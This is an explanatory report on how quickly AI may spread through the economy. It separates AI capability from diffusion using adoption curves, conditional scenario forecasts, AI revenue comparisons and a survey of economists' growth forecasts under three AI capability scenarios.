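# How fast AI will spread through the economy: capability, adoption and firms staffed by AI

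## What capability, diffusion and hiring constraints mean

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform work within a few years, and others expect this to take decades. It is often unclear whether they disagree about how capable AI will be or about how quickly the economy will adopt it.

Capability and diffusion are easy to run together because most people who give a date have views on both. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes one camp that expects demand for labour to collapse across much of the economy "within just a few years". Its members assume that AI will soon manage most white-collar tasks and that employers will adopt it quickly. The camp that expects several decades doubts both assumptions. It is therefore hard to infer from a date alone why someone holds it. If a much better system appears, someone whose slow forecast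 rests on doubts about AI's capability should revise it, while someone who doubts that firms can reorganise themselves might hardly revise theirs at all.

Most of the terms here come from economists, who have studied the spread of technologies since at least the 1950s. The example for all of them is an accounting firm with forty staff that keeps books and prepares tax returns for small businesses. A software company offers the firm an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with many steps largely on its own, opening files and using other software.

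### Capability and diffusion

Capability is what an AI system can do at a stated cost and reliability, whether or not anyone uses it. The definition includes cost and reliability because both affect how much the system saves its user. Suppose an accountant needs three hours to prepare a tax return, and an AI agent produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If one return in twenty contains a serious error, and nobody can tell which one, an accountant has to check them all. If each check takes two and a half hours, the firm saves at most half an hour of the accountant's time per return.

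*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists and other forecasters, told respondents to treat a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the work as inexpensively and as reliably as humans do it today. By that strict standard, the agent cannot yet prepare tax returns, even if most of its returns look good. By a looser standard, such as producing a correct return most of the time, it can, and a firm that leaves it idle is slow to adopt it. Two people can therefore disagree about whether capability or adoption is holding the agent back only because they define capability differently.

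Some cases are hard to classify under any standard. For example, the agent may not know that one client mixes family spending into the business account, which a new employee would learn within a month. That could count as a missing capability, since a human would learn it, or as part of the work of fitting a capable system into a particular firm. Disagreement over how to classify such cases recurs in much of the debate.

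Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and public bodies after it becomes available. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes diffusion from invention, innovation and adoption. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them, such as the bookkeeping agent. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use the product, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that availability alone does not count. The software company can put its agent online for every accounting firm in the country in an afternoon, but the firms' staff still have to change how they work. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, and it may also require changes to organisations,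 norms and laws.

Economists measure diffusion in several ways, which can give very different results for the same technology. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place. If the agent appears in 2026 and the first accounting firm in Portugal starts using it in 2029, Portugal's adoption lag is three years, regardless of whether or when the country's other accounting firms adopt it.

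Intensity of use is how much adopters use a technology, as distinct from how many have adopted it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the economic literature, point out that the traditional measure counts a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. They address this by looking at total use. Card payments per person, for instance, equal the fraction of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder. In accounting, suppose half of all firms use the agent and it handles 4% of the working hours in those firms. If the firms are of similar size, the agent handles 2% of the profession's hours. Both 50% and 2% are correct adoption figures, so we need to know what kind of adoption a figure measures before using it in a forecast.

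AI may also be a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), who set out the idea in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, call the last property "innovational complementarities", meaning that when the general technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. A better language model makes it worthwhile to write better tax software, which more accounting firms then have a reason to buy. As a result, the technology spreading in year ten is somewhat different from the one that began to spread in year one.

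### The adoption curve

Take the number of accounting firms that use the agent, divide it by the number that could, and plot the result against time. The traditional finding is an S-shape: a slow start, a steep middle, then a levelling-off. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve,

A(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where A(t) is the share of firms that have adopted by time t. L is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. The midpoint t₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the speed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, an early use of the curve, fitted it to the spread of hybrid seed among American farmers and summed up each area by three such numbers, which he called origins, slopes and ceilings.

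The growth parameter k is easier to judge once it becomes a length of time. Write p for the share of the ceiling that adoption has reached, so that p = A/L. Rearranging the formula gives

t = t₀ + (1/k) × ln(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.2, at p = 0.9 and about −2.2 at p = 0.1, so the time from 10% to 90% is 2 × ln 9 / k, or roughly 4.4/k. The accounting profession takes 22 years to go from 10% to 90% if k is 0.2 a year, and about 7 if k is 0.6. The value of k can therefore account for much of the difference between "a few years" and "decades".

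The wait before 10% can also be long. Going from 1% to 10% takes about 2.4/k years, which is 12 years at the slower speed and 4 at the faster. Percentage growth in those years is high even on the slow curve, where the number of adopters rises by about 22% a year, compared with about 82% on the fast one. Forecasters can't work out the ceiling, L, from these early figures alone and have to base their view of it on something else. While adoption is low, the curve is very nearly exponential, so a ceiling of 30% with an early midpoint fits the data about as well as a ceiling of 90% with a later one.

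The 10% and 90% marks are a convention. *The 'b's' Knees* (Levinson, 2026) compares rules for dating the start and end of rapid growth, and shows that the common symmetric ones are different percentage windows on the same curve. With k = 0.2, growth from 10% to 90% takes about 22 years, while growth from 15% to 85% takes about 17. Levinson warns that readers can mistake such differences for real disagreement about how a technology spreads.

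Economists disagree about why adoption starts slowly, and the answer affects how far capability can be separated from diffusion. Comin and Mestieri set out several explanations. In "epidemic" models, firms hold back because they lack information, which they can get only from firms that have already adopted, and at first there are few of those. In "probit" models, every firm may know about the agent, but costs and profits differ between firms, and those with the most to gain adopt first. In a third explanation, early firms experiment with rival products until the rest start to copy them. If word of mouth sets the pace, k depends mostly on the economy. If costs and profits set it, a cheaper or more reliable agent is enough to bring in the next group of firms, so better AI spreads faster. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that k is the same for every new technology.

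The logistic curve describes the share of adopters well, but it does much worse when the measure includes how intensively they use the technology. Comin and Mestieri report that it fit poorly in 53% of 3,921 technology-country pairs. In over half of those cases, the ceiling kept rising, while the formula assumes a fixed one. A general-purpose technology that improves as it spreads seems especially likely to behave that way. So although the curve works well for turning a claim about speed into a number of years, it is a poor way to predict how much of an accountant's work AI will eventually do.

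### How a forecast combines the two

A forecast of AI's economic effects is, in the terms used by Karger and colleagues, a joint forecast of capability and diffusion. The way to take it apart is to describe a few scenarios for capability, ask how likely each one is, and then ask for a conditional forecast: what would happen to the economy on the assumption that this scenario came true. If the scenarios do not overlap and between them cover every possibility, the overall forecast is

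E[Y] = Σ P(s) × E[Y | s]

that is, the probability of each scenario s times the outcome Y expected in it, summed over the scenarios.

Karger and colleagues used three scenarios, all set in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses every freelance software engineer, along with paralegals and clerical staff. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or integration difficulties could delay real use.

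The table applies the formula to accounting, with invented numbers. The outcome is the share of accounting hours that AI agents handle ten years from now.

| Forecaster | Probability of slow, moderate, rapid progress | Share of hours expected in each | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20%, 40%, 40% | 5%, 20%, 60% | 33% |
| B | 60%, 30%, 10% | 5%, 20%, 60% | 15% |
| C | 20%, 40%, 40% | 5%, 10%, 25% | 15% |
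| D | 60%, 30%, 10% | 5%, 10%, 25% | 8.5% |

For A the sum is 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 33. B and C both arrive at 15%, but for different reasons. B doubts that the AI will be very good, while C expects the same AI as A but thinks accounting firms will be slow to use it. If rapid progress became certain, B would move to 60% and C only to 25%.

D shares B's doubts about the AI and C's doubts about the firms. The gap between A and D is 24.5 points. If we change A's probabilities first, they account for 18 of those points and the conditional outcomes account for the other 6.5, but changing the outcomes first reverses these shares. Because the two sources of disagreement multiply each other, the share attributed to each can depend on the method of calculation. A variance decomposition, which splits the total spread of forecasts into parts with different sources, therefore requires a choice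 about how to assign these shares.

The scenarios also specify AI capability only for 2030, but Karger and colleagues asked about the economy in both 2030 and 2050. Two people who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may still imagine very different AI in 2050. Their conditional forecasts can therefore differ because they disagree about capability, even though this will look like disagreement about the economy.

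### The hiring constraint

A hiring constraint is a limit on a firm's growth set by the time, cost and risk of finding, vetting and training workers. If the accounting firm wins twice as many clients this spring, it cannot serve them all until it has recruited and trained more staff, some of whom may turn out to be poor hires. In many trades, as Tawil notes, people build their skills through apprenticeships that last years. An AI-staffed firm, in which agents do most of the work, might avoid much of this constraint. Once it has one agent that prepares returns well, it can run a hundred equally good copies at any hour without training each one. It would still need clients, computing power and some people. Tawil expects employers to keep teams of humans who direct the agents and verify their output, at least in the short term, and licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict what AI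 may legally do. How many people the firm must hire therefore depends heavily on the span of control, the number of agents that one manager can supervise well. If an accountant can oversee ten, a firm with a hundred agents must still recruit ten accountants in the ordinary way.

AI could also spread through the growth of new firms staffed by AI. The traditional measure of diffusion counts adopters among a fixed number of potential adopters, which works well when existing firms take up a technology one after another. But if a market had a thousand accounting firms and one entrant staffed by AI took half of their clients in five years, only about 0.1% of firms would have adopted AI, while AI would be doing up to half of the work.

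## Arguments over whether slow adoption is a sign of missing capability

In late 2025, firms used AI heavily for writing software but much less for other work. A common explanation was that new technologies take a long time to spread. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse, and argued that firms would already be using AI widely if it could do the work.

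### Comparing adoption with hiring

Patel argues that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on an AI system with the abilities of a human professional. They hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow, bad hires are expensive, and employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, as buyers do in a market for lemons. Such an AI would be much easier to take on. It could read a company's message history and shared files in minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. A company that trusted one copy could start as many more as it liked. Because companies spend nowhere near trillions on AI, Patel concludes that the AI they can buy must be far less capable than a human professional.

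Patel thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook image-classification problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked why employers value people. The biologist's lab prepares its slides in its own way, and building a separate training process for each small task would not be worthwhile. A person learns hundreds of such tasks from a few words of explanation or from practice.

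Patel sees further evidence in how AI companies train their models. The companies pay for practice environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which he argues would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills by themselves. One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every customer teach it again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

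This is a good argument against the claim that AI can already do most office jobs and firms are merely slow to notice. But it leaves open whether firms make full use of the weaker AI they have. Suppose the accounting firm's agent cannot do an accountant's job but could match receipts to bank statements for every client. The firm would never hire a person just for that, so the ease of hiring is little guide to how soon it will use the agent for the task. Even if the agent is good enough, it takes time for somebody at the firm to see the possibility, connect the agent to the firm's software and change how the staff work.

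Patel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, within a decade or two. His view implies that AI would then spread very quickly, so slow adoption before AGI would be a poor guide to the speed afterwards.

### Skilled immigrants as a model for AI

Patel borrows a comparison between AGI and immigrants from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. When people say new technologies take a long time to enter the economy, Byrnes asks how highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants enter it immediately. He says AGI will be able to enter it the same way.

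Forecasts of adoption depend on what we compare AI with. If AI is like earlier machines, we should expect firms to take decades to learn to use it, but if it is like a skilled new immigrant, it will do most of the adapting itself. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, complains that economists think of AI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, when AGI would in many ways be closer to labour. By AGI he means a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies. Unlike a machine, which sits idle until somebody finds a use for it, this kind of AGI could find uses for itself, and could start a competitor if existing firms ignored it.

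An obvious objection is that Byrnes has picked the immigrants who integrate fastest. Many newcomers can find odd jobs within weeks, but hardly any run an important trading desk at a bank by then. *Can immigrants ever earn as much as native workers?*, a research overview from IZA World of Labor, notes that labour migrants and refugees who do not assimilate often end up marginalised or confined to ethnic enclaves. Byrnes can reply that he meant only skilled and enterprising people. But then the comparison shows only that AI will spread quickly if it resembles the people who integrate quickly, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it will.

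Immigrants also enter an economy that already has arrangements for employing people. Employers know how to write a contract for a human bookkeeper, licensing bodies know how to examine one, and clients know roughly whom to blame for a mistake. Even if an AI bookkeeper were just as skilled, its adoption might have to wait until someone settles who is liable for its errors. Patel's comparison with hiring has the same problem, because hiring depends partly on a legal and social system that took a long time to build.

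A different objection, from a reader of Byrnes's post, was that AI needs chips and electricity and can grow only as fast as the scarcest input allows. Byrnes answered that people or AIs would redesign products around any scarce part, and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. The reader also thought that economists leave out AI that founds companies because they do not expect AI to be able to do so, and that the whole dispute is therefore about how capable people expect AI to become. Byrnes partly agrees. He has little quarrel with economists who say that AGI would change everything but do not expect it soon, and objects instead to those who have never considered the possibility.

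He also does not think that AGI exists yet. He says a language model that tried to found a company and run it for years would "crash and burn". His comparison is therefore a forecast of very fast adoption in one scenario, and it does not show how likely that scenario is.

### Speed limits that better AI might not remove

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the conditional forecast itself. They argue that invention, application development and adoption each have their own speed limit, and that the later limits would still apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

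Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a limit on applications is the self-driving car. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars improve in a similar way, with better technology allowing more driving, which yields data for the next improvement. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect milder versions of this problem in ordinary work. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this cycle of use and improvement in each industry, and in each firm for complex tasks. Privacy concerns also make firms reluctant to share data that would speed up the cycle.

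On adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor point to about fifty uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as assessing insurance risks or the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still rely on simple, decades-old techniques, largely because complex models are harder to test for safety. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In testing, the tool had used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. A hospital would not have that information when it needed the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even where safety matters less, people need time to change their habits and organisations need time to restructure, as factories did after electrification.

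They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so they do not mean that AI will be unimportant. They consider slow diffusion the median outcome but do not claim to be certain of it.

Their evidence is strongest for high-stakes decisions, where regulators or the fear of disaster would slow the adoption of even very good AI. It is weaker for much office work, where a mistake costs a little money and someone can correct it the next day. Past technologies such as electricity could not work out how to fit into a firm, so their history shows how long people take to reorganise around a tool. Patel and Byrnes are talking about AI that would do much of the reorganising itself.

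*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary published by Second Thoughts, reads the essay as claiming that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one. If so, the pace of progress depends almost entirely on how long a round takes. The commentary adds that people with fast timelines might reply that developers can improve some skills, especially coding, in the laboratory. On this view, an AI that became superhuman at coding might have acquired general abilities that let it advance quickly in other areas without much feedback from users. That would weaken the limit on applications, although hospitals and regulators would still need time to approve the results.

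### Amodei's reply to Patel

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel repeated his argument to Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amodei disagreed that diffusion was just an excuse, but he also disagreed with people who expect AI to spread at the speed of earlier technologies. He described two fast exponentials, one in what models can do and one, lagging behind it, in their spread through the economy.

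His best example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a developer can set up very easily. Even so, individual developers and start-ups adopt new features and products many months before a large food company does. At the large company, lawyers have to review the product, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Leaders have to see why it is worth spending, say, $50 million, and explain this to the managers below them, who have to plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers.

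This is useful evidence because the start-up and the food company are buying the same product, so a general lack of capability cannot explain why one would adopt it months before the other. Differences in the work might still explain part of the gap, as an agent may do well on a start-up's new code and badly on a large company's old systems. Amodei is also speaking from his own company's sales experience, which outsiders cannot easily check. The delays he describes last for months, so they are evidence that diffusion lags exist but not that they last for decades, and he adds that many large customers are taking shortcuts in their usual procurement process.

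Amodei also attributes some of the delay to what this report calls a lack of capability. When Patel asked when AI could replace his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, Amodei said that one obstacle to deployment was that models could not yet use a computer reliably enough. Their scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from roughly 15% to between 65% and 70% in about fifteen months.

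The two men differ more sharply over learning on the job. Amodei argues that a model can often do without it. A new engineer might take six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context, the text available to it while it works. Patel replies that programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs to know is already in the code. Amodei thinks broad training and learning within the context may be enough to produce trillions of dollars in revenue. Patel doubts that AI will change the world very much unless it can learn as employees do.

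They disagree less about diffusion. Amodei said he did not believe AI was "basically at AGI", and Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown. Amodei had a hunch that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one or two years away, perhaps three. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow within another year or two, or five at most, though he doubted it would take that long.

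These guesses affect how much computing capacity Anthropic buys, which it has to commit to a year or two in advance. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt if it bought enough for $1 trillion of annual revenue and received only $800 billion. He gave uncertainty about diffusion as his reason for buying less. But a company that privately doubted its technical forecast would also buy less, so Anthropic's caution does not prove that the uncertainty is about diffusion.

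### What AI revenue can tell us

Patel's main numerical evidence is that AI companies earn very little compared with what knowledge workers are paid. He put those workers' wages at tens of trillions of dollars a year and the companies' revenue "4 orders of magnitude" lower, or about one ten-thousandth as much. His revenue estimate was too low by roughly a factor of ten even when he wrote it. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current pace) at over $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Amodei gave a figure of $9 billion to $10 billion for Anthropic, for a combined total of about $30 billion.

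The latest figures are much higher but less certain. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relied on an unnamed source for the run rate at the end of July. For OpenAI, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) gave the lower of two recent estimates in August. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) gave the higher one at the end of September, citing unnamed sources. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks would be remarkable, so it seems sensible to calculate with both estimates.

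The table compares these totals with two wage bills. The first, $20 trillion, is a low reading of Patel's "tens of trillions" for knowledge workers. The second, $50 trillion, is the figure he gave Amodei for human wages in general.

| Date and OpenAI estimate | Combined run rate | Share of $20 trillion | Share of $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $30 billion | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| Summer 2026, lower estimate | $105 billion | 0.53% | 0.21% |
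| September 2026, higher estimate | $135 billion | 0.68% | 0.27% |

The gap was about three orders of magnitude at the end of 2025 and is now between two and three. Including other AI companies' revenue would narrow it a little further. Patel had expected AI models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and these two companies may have passed the first hundred billion in 2026. If the source is right, Anthropic's run rate also rose more than sixfold in seven months, although Amodei had guessed that growth would slow somewhat from tenfold a year.

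Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does, because it depends on price. If AI only did work that people would otherwise have done for wages, then

revenue ÷ wages = (share of work done by AI) × (price of AI work ÷ wage for the same work)

Suppose an accountant earns $150 for preparing a tax return, and an AI agent that needs no checking does it for $3. If agents prepared every tax return in the country, their makers would earn only 2% of what accountants used to earn for the same work. Similarly, AI revenue equal to 0.27% of wages could mean that AI does 0.27% of the work at full human prices, 2.7% at a tenth of those prices or 13.5% at a fiftieth.

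Competition makes the low prices more likely. If several companies sell similar models, each can win customers by undercutting the others, until the price is close to the cost of running the model. Patel expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, since none has managed to keep a lasting lead. That weakens his assumption that companies would spend trillions on AI workers. They still might, because a shortage of chips could keep prices up for a while and customers may buy much more of a service once it becomes cheap, but capability alone does not guarantee it.

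AI revenue can also overstate how much work AI does. Some of it comes from people who use chatbots for fun, and some from firms whose staff work just as many hours as before. We can't convert revenue into a share of work without knowing the prices and what customers do with the product.

Low revenue is evidence against the idea that AI already does most knowledge work. If it did, today's revenue would imply a price below about 1% of wages, and we would expect to see many accountants and lawyers with nothing to do. But revenue doesn't show why AI does so little. An accounting firm that hasn't bought an agent pays nothing for it, whether the agent is incompetent or the partners have never tried it.

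### Where capability ends and diffusion begins

Patel reaches a different conclusion from Narayanan and Kapoor, but all three say that models improve faster on tests than in real work, and they think this is partly because jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. Patel treats an AI's inability to pick up this knowledge as a missing capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a limit on how quickly people can develop applications. All three would expect the accounting firm's agent to struggle with the client who mixes family spending into the business account.

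A more useful way to compare these arguments is to ask which obstacles to adoption would disappear if AI could learn a job as well as a skilled employee.

| Obstacle | Would AI that learns like a skilled employee remove it? |
|---|---|
| The firm's habits and preferences are unwritten | Mostly |
| The AI makes too many errors to work unchecked | Often, if it learns from corrections |
| Old software and permissions need changing | Partly, since the AI could do the work but someone must authorise it |
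| Managers need persuading that it is worth the money | Partly, since better results are more persuasive |
| The law requires a licensed person or official approval | No, unless the law changes |
| A new drug needs testing and manufacture | Partly, since trials and factories still take time |

Amodei finds the last row the hardest to speed up. AI might design a cure, but people still have to make it and regulators have to approve it, and he notes that even the Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone. The economist Luis Garicano also uses biotechnology as an example in Epoch AI's *Luis Garicano not so simple macroeconomics of AI*. He does not rule out a very large acceleration in growth, but he expects several obstacles to delay it, even when researchers can generate as many ideas for new proteins as they want.

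How much of the table counts as diffusion depends on how capability is defined. If a capable AI must do everything a good new employee does to become useful, including learning local habits and winning the manager's trust, the first four rows are largely matters of capability. Capable AI will then spread quickly almost by definition, except where legal or physical constraints prevent it. If capability means something narrower, such as passing a professional exam, nearly everything in the table counts as diffusion, and slow adoption is no evidence either way about whether AI is capable.

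Patel comes close to making his claim true by definition. He says he would once have expected a model as good as those of 2025 to automate half of knowledge work, and that because AI has not earned the trillions in revenue this would imply, his old definition of AGI was too narrow. He can reasonably conclude that jobs involve more than he had realised. But if low revenue is enough to show that AI falls short of AGI, he can no longer use how fast AGI spreads as evidence of anything, because AGI that spread slowly would not count as AGI.

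Researchers can avoid this by deciding how to test capability before they look at adoption. The standard that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents, that AI must do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, is a good start. To settle the argument with Patel, the test would also have to last long enough to include learning on the job. For example, researchers could give an agent the same files, instructions and corrections as a new bookkeeper and compare the two after six months. If the agent did as well at lower cost, any further delay in using it for similar work would be due to slow diffusion.

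### What would prove each side wrong

Patel would be wrong if AI passed tests of this kind in many occupations and firms still left it unused for years, even though no law or chip shortage prevented them from using it. His view that AI needs to learn on the job would also look doubtful if AI companies reached trillions in revenue with models that could not do so, which Amodei thinks is possible. An easier test would be to keep one model on sale at a fixed price for two years. If firms increasingly used it for the same kinds of work, they must have been using it too little at the start. But AI companies replace their models too often for this test to give a clear result.

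Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be weakened if a large industry handed over much of its work to AI within a year or two of a suitable system appearing. That share would have to be measured in hours of work, not number of users. Fast adoption in hospitals or courts would seriously weaken their view, but fast adoption in programming alone would weaken it less, because programmers can easily test much of their work and undo many mistakes.

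Byrnes's comparison is harder to test now because it applies only to AI that can found a company and run it for years without help. He would be wrong if such AI existed and still took decades to spread, but slow adoption of weaker AI is not evidence against his view.

Amodei will have underestimated the obstacles to adoption if his "country of geniuses" arrives and revenue is still far below the trillions five years later. He will have overestimated those obstacles if large, cautious companies adopt it as soon as start-ups do. If AI that capable never arrives, his forecast of capability will have been wrong, but his forecast of how fast it would spread will remain untested.

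## What surveys of forecasters show about the source of disagreement

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, lists fourteen published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth. They range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to about 30 points. Ten are 1.5 points or less, and two are 2.5 and 2.8 points. The two highest come from models in which AI takes over most or all work. The model by the economists Korinek and Suh gives 18% growth a year, and Epoch AI's gives 30%. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, the lowest forecast would make it 0.7% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and the highest would make it more than ten times as large.

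Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI's capabilities will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human services. If he is right, most forecasters who agreed on how fast capabilities will improve would also give similar forecasts of economic growth.

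### What the published forecasts assume

The forecasts in the collection can't easily settle this, because they differ in several assumptions at once. The lowest is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the American economy, and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With a 27% saving in labour costs on each, he calculates that productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade.

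The 20% is about capability, but the 23% is harder to classify. If capability includes cost, the 23% is about capability too, because a task that AI can do only at a loss counts as one it can't yet do. But the International Monetary Fund used Acemoglu's method in a forecast for Europe, and Cunningham's summary of that forecast lists the same 23% as an adoption rate. The economists Aghion and Bunel put their own estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 points a year, almost ten times his result. How much of that gap is about AI's capability depends partly on whether we classify numbers like the 23% as capability or adoption.

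In the two models at the high end, growth depends on how quickly machines become able to do more tasks, and Cunningham lists no separate assumption about adoption for either. The lower forecasts often have one. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, for example, assumes that 40% to 50% of workers will use AI by the end of its first decade. The high and low forecasts therefore differ over both capability and adoption, and the collection alone can't show which matters more. Epoch AI's model gives the largest number in the collection, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't personally expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

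### Asking about the same AI

A better test is to describe the same AI to everyone and see whether they still disagree. Karger and colleagues did this in a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey. They gave a probability for each of the three scenarios for AI in 2030, and forecast the economy both overall and under each scenario.

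The scenarios cover much more than software. In the slow one, AI writes good literature reviews and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid one, AI can shorten years of research to months or days and run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios do not specify how widely firms would use such AI.

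The table gives the economists' answers. Growth is the average annual rate over the five years to 2030, and the last two columns show the share of work hours in which people use generative AI.

| Scenario | Average probability | Median growth | Range of the middle half | AI-assisted hours, 2030 | AI-assisted hours, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.2% | 8.0% | 25.0% |
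| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.2% to 3.0% | 12.9% | 44.7% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% to 4.5% | 24.2% | 62.0% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.0% to 3.0% | 10.1% | 40.0% |

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet their overall growth forecast is barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. These forecasts are consistent, since weighting the three growth medians by their probabilities gives about 2.5%. The economists don't expect even very capable AI to change growth much by 2030.

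If Cunningham were right about this group, their forecasts should move closer together when they are told which AI scenario to assume. They move slightly closer in the slow and moderate scenarios but spread out in the rapid one, where the middle half of forecasts spans 1.6 points instead of 1.0.

The comparison between economists and AI experts supports the same conclusion. The AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a 62% chance, almost the same as the economists did. But assuming rapid progress, the AI experts' median growth forecast for the five years to 2050 was 5.3%, compared with 3.5% for the economists.

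### The variance decomposition

Karger and colleagues also measured the disagreement with a variance decomposition. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. They imagined picking a forecaster at random, then a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, and then a growth rate from the forecaster's range for that scenario. Growth rates picked this way vary for four reasons: forecasters are unsure which scenario will happen, they are unsure what growth would be in each one, and they disagree with one another about both.

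They illustrate this with two invented forecasters, here called Ann and Ben. Ann gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8.0% if it happens and 2.0% if it doesn't. Ben gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6.0% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both of their growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

Ann and Ben give the rapid scenario a 25% chance on average. Ann gives it four times as much probability as Ben, so her forecast counts four times as much as his in the pooled average for that scenario. That average is 7.6%, which is 5.36 percentage points higher than the pooled average of 2.24% without rapid progress. The table shows the calculation of the four parts alongside the real results for the economists' 2030 growth forecasts.

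| Source of variance | Calculation for Ann and Ben | Amount | Share | Share among the economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 | 0.19 | 3% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.165 × 5.36² | 4.74 | 78% | 4.9% |
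| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.0225 × 5.36² | 0.65 | 11% | 0.3% |

In the second row, 0.64 is the variance between Ann's and Ben's expected growth with rapid progress, and 0.04 is the variance without it. In the third row, 0.165 is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9, which measure how unsure each of them is about the scenario. In the last row, 0.0225 is the variance of their two probabilities, 40% and 10%.

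To find the source of disagreement, we can ignore the first and third rows, which would be there even if everyone gave identical answers. Ann and Ben disagree mostly about capability (11%, compared with 3% for what happens within a scenario). The economists disagree mostly about what happens within a scenario (16.1%, compared with 0.3% for capability).

### Why the capability part is so small

The economists disagree about how capable AI will become. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so moving from 6.7% to 20% changes the expected growth rate by about 0.13 points (0.133 × 1). Their growth forecasts within the rapid scenario differ far more, with the middle half spanning 1.6 points.

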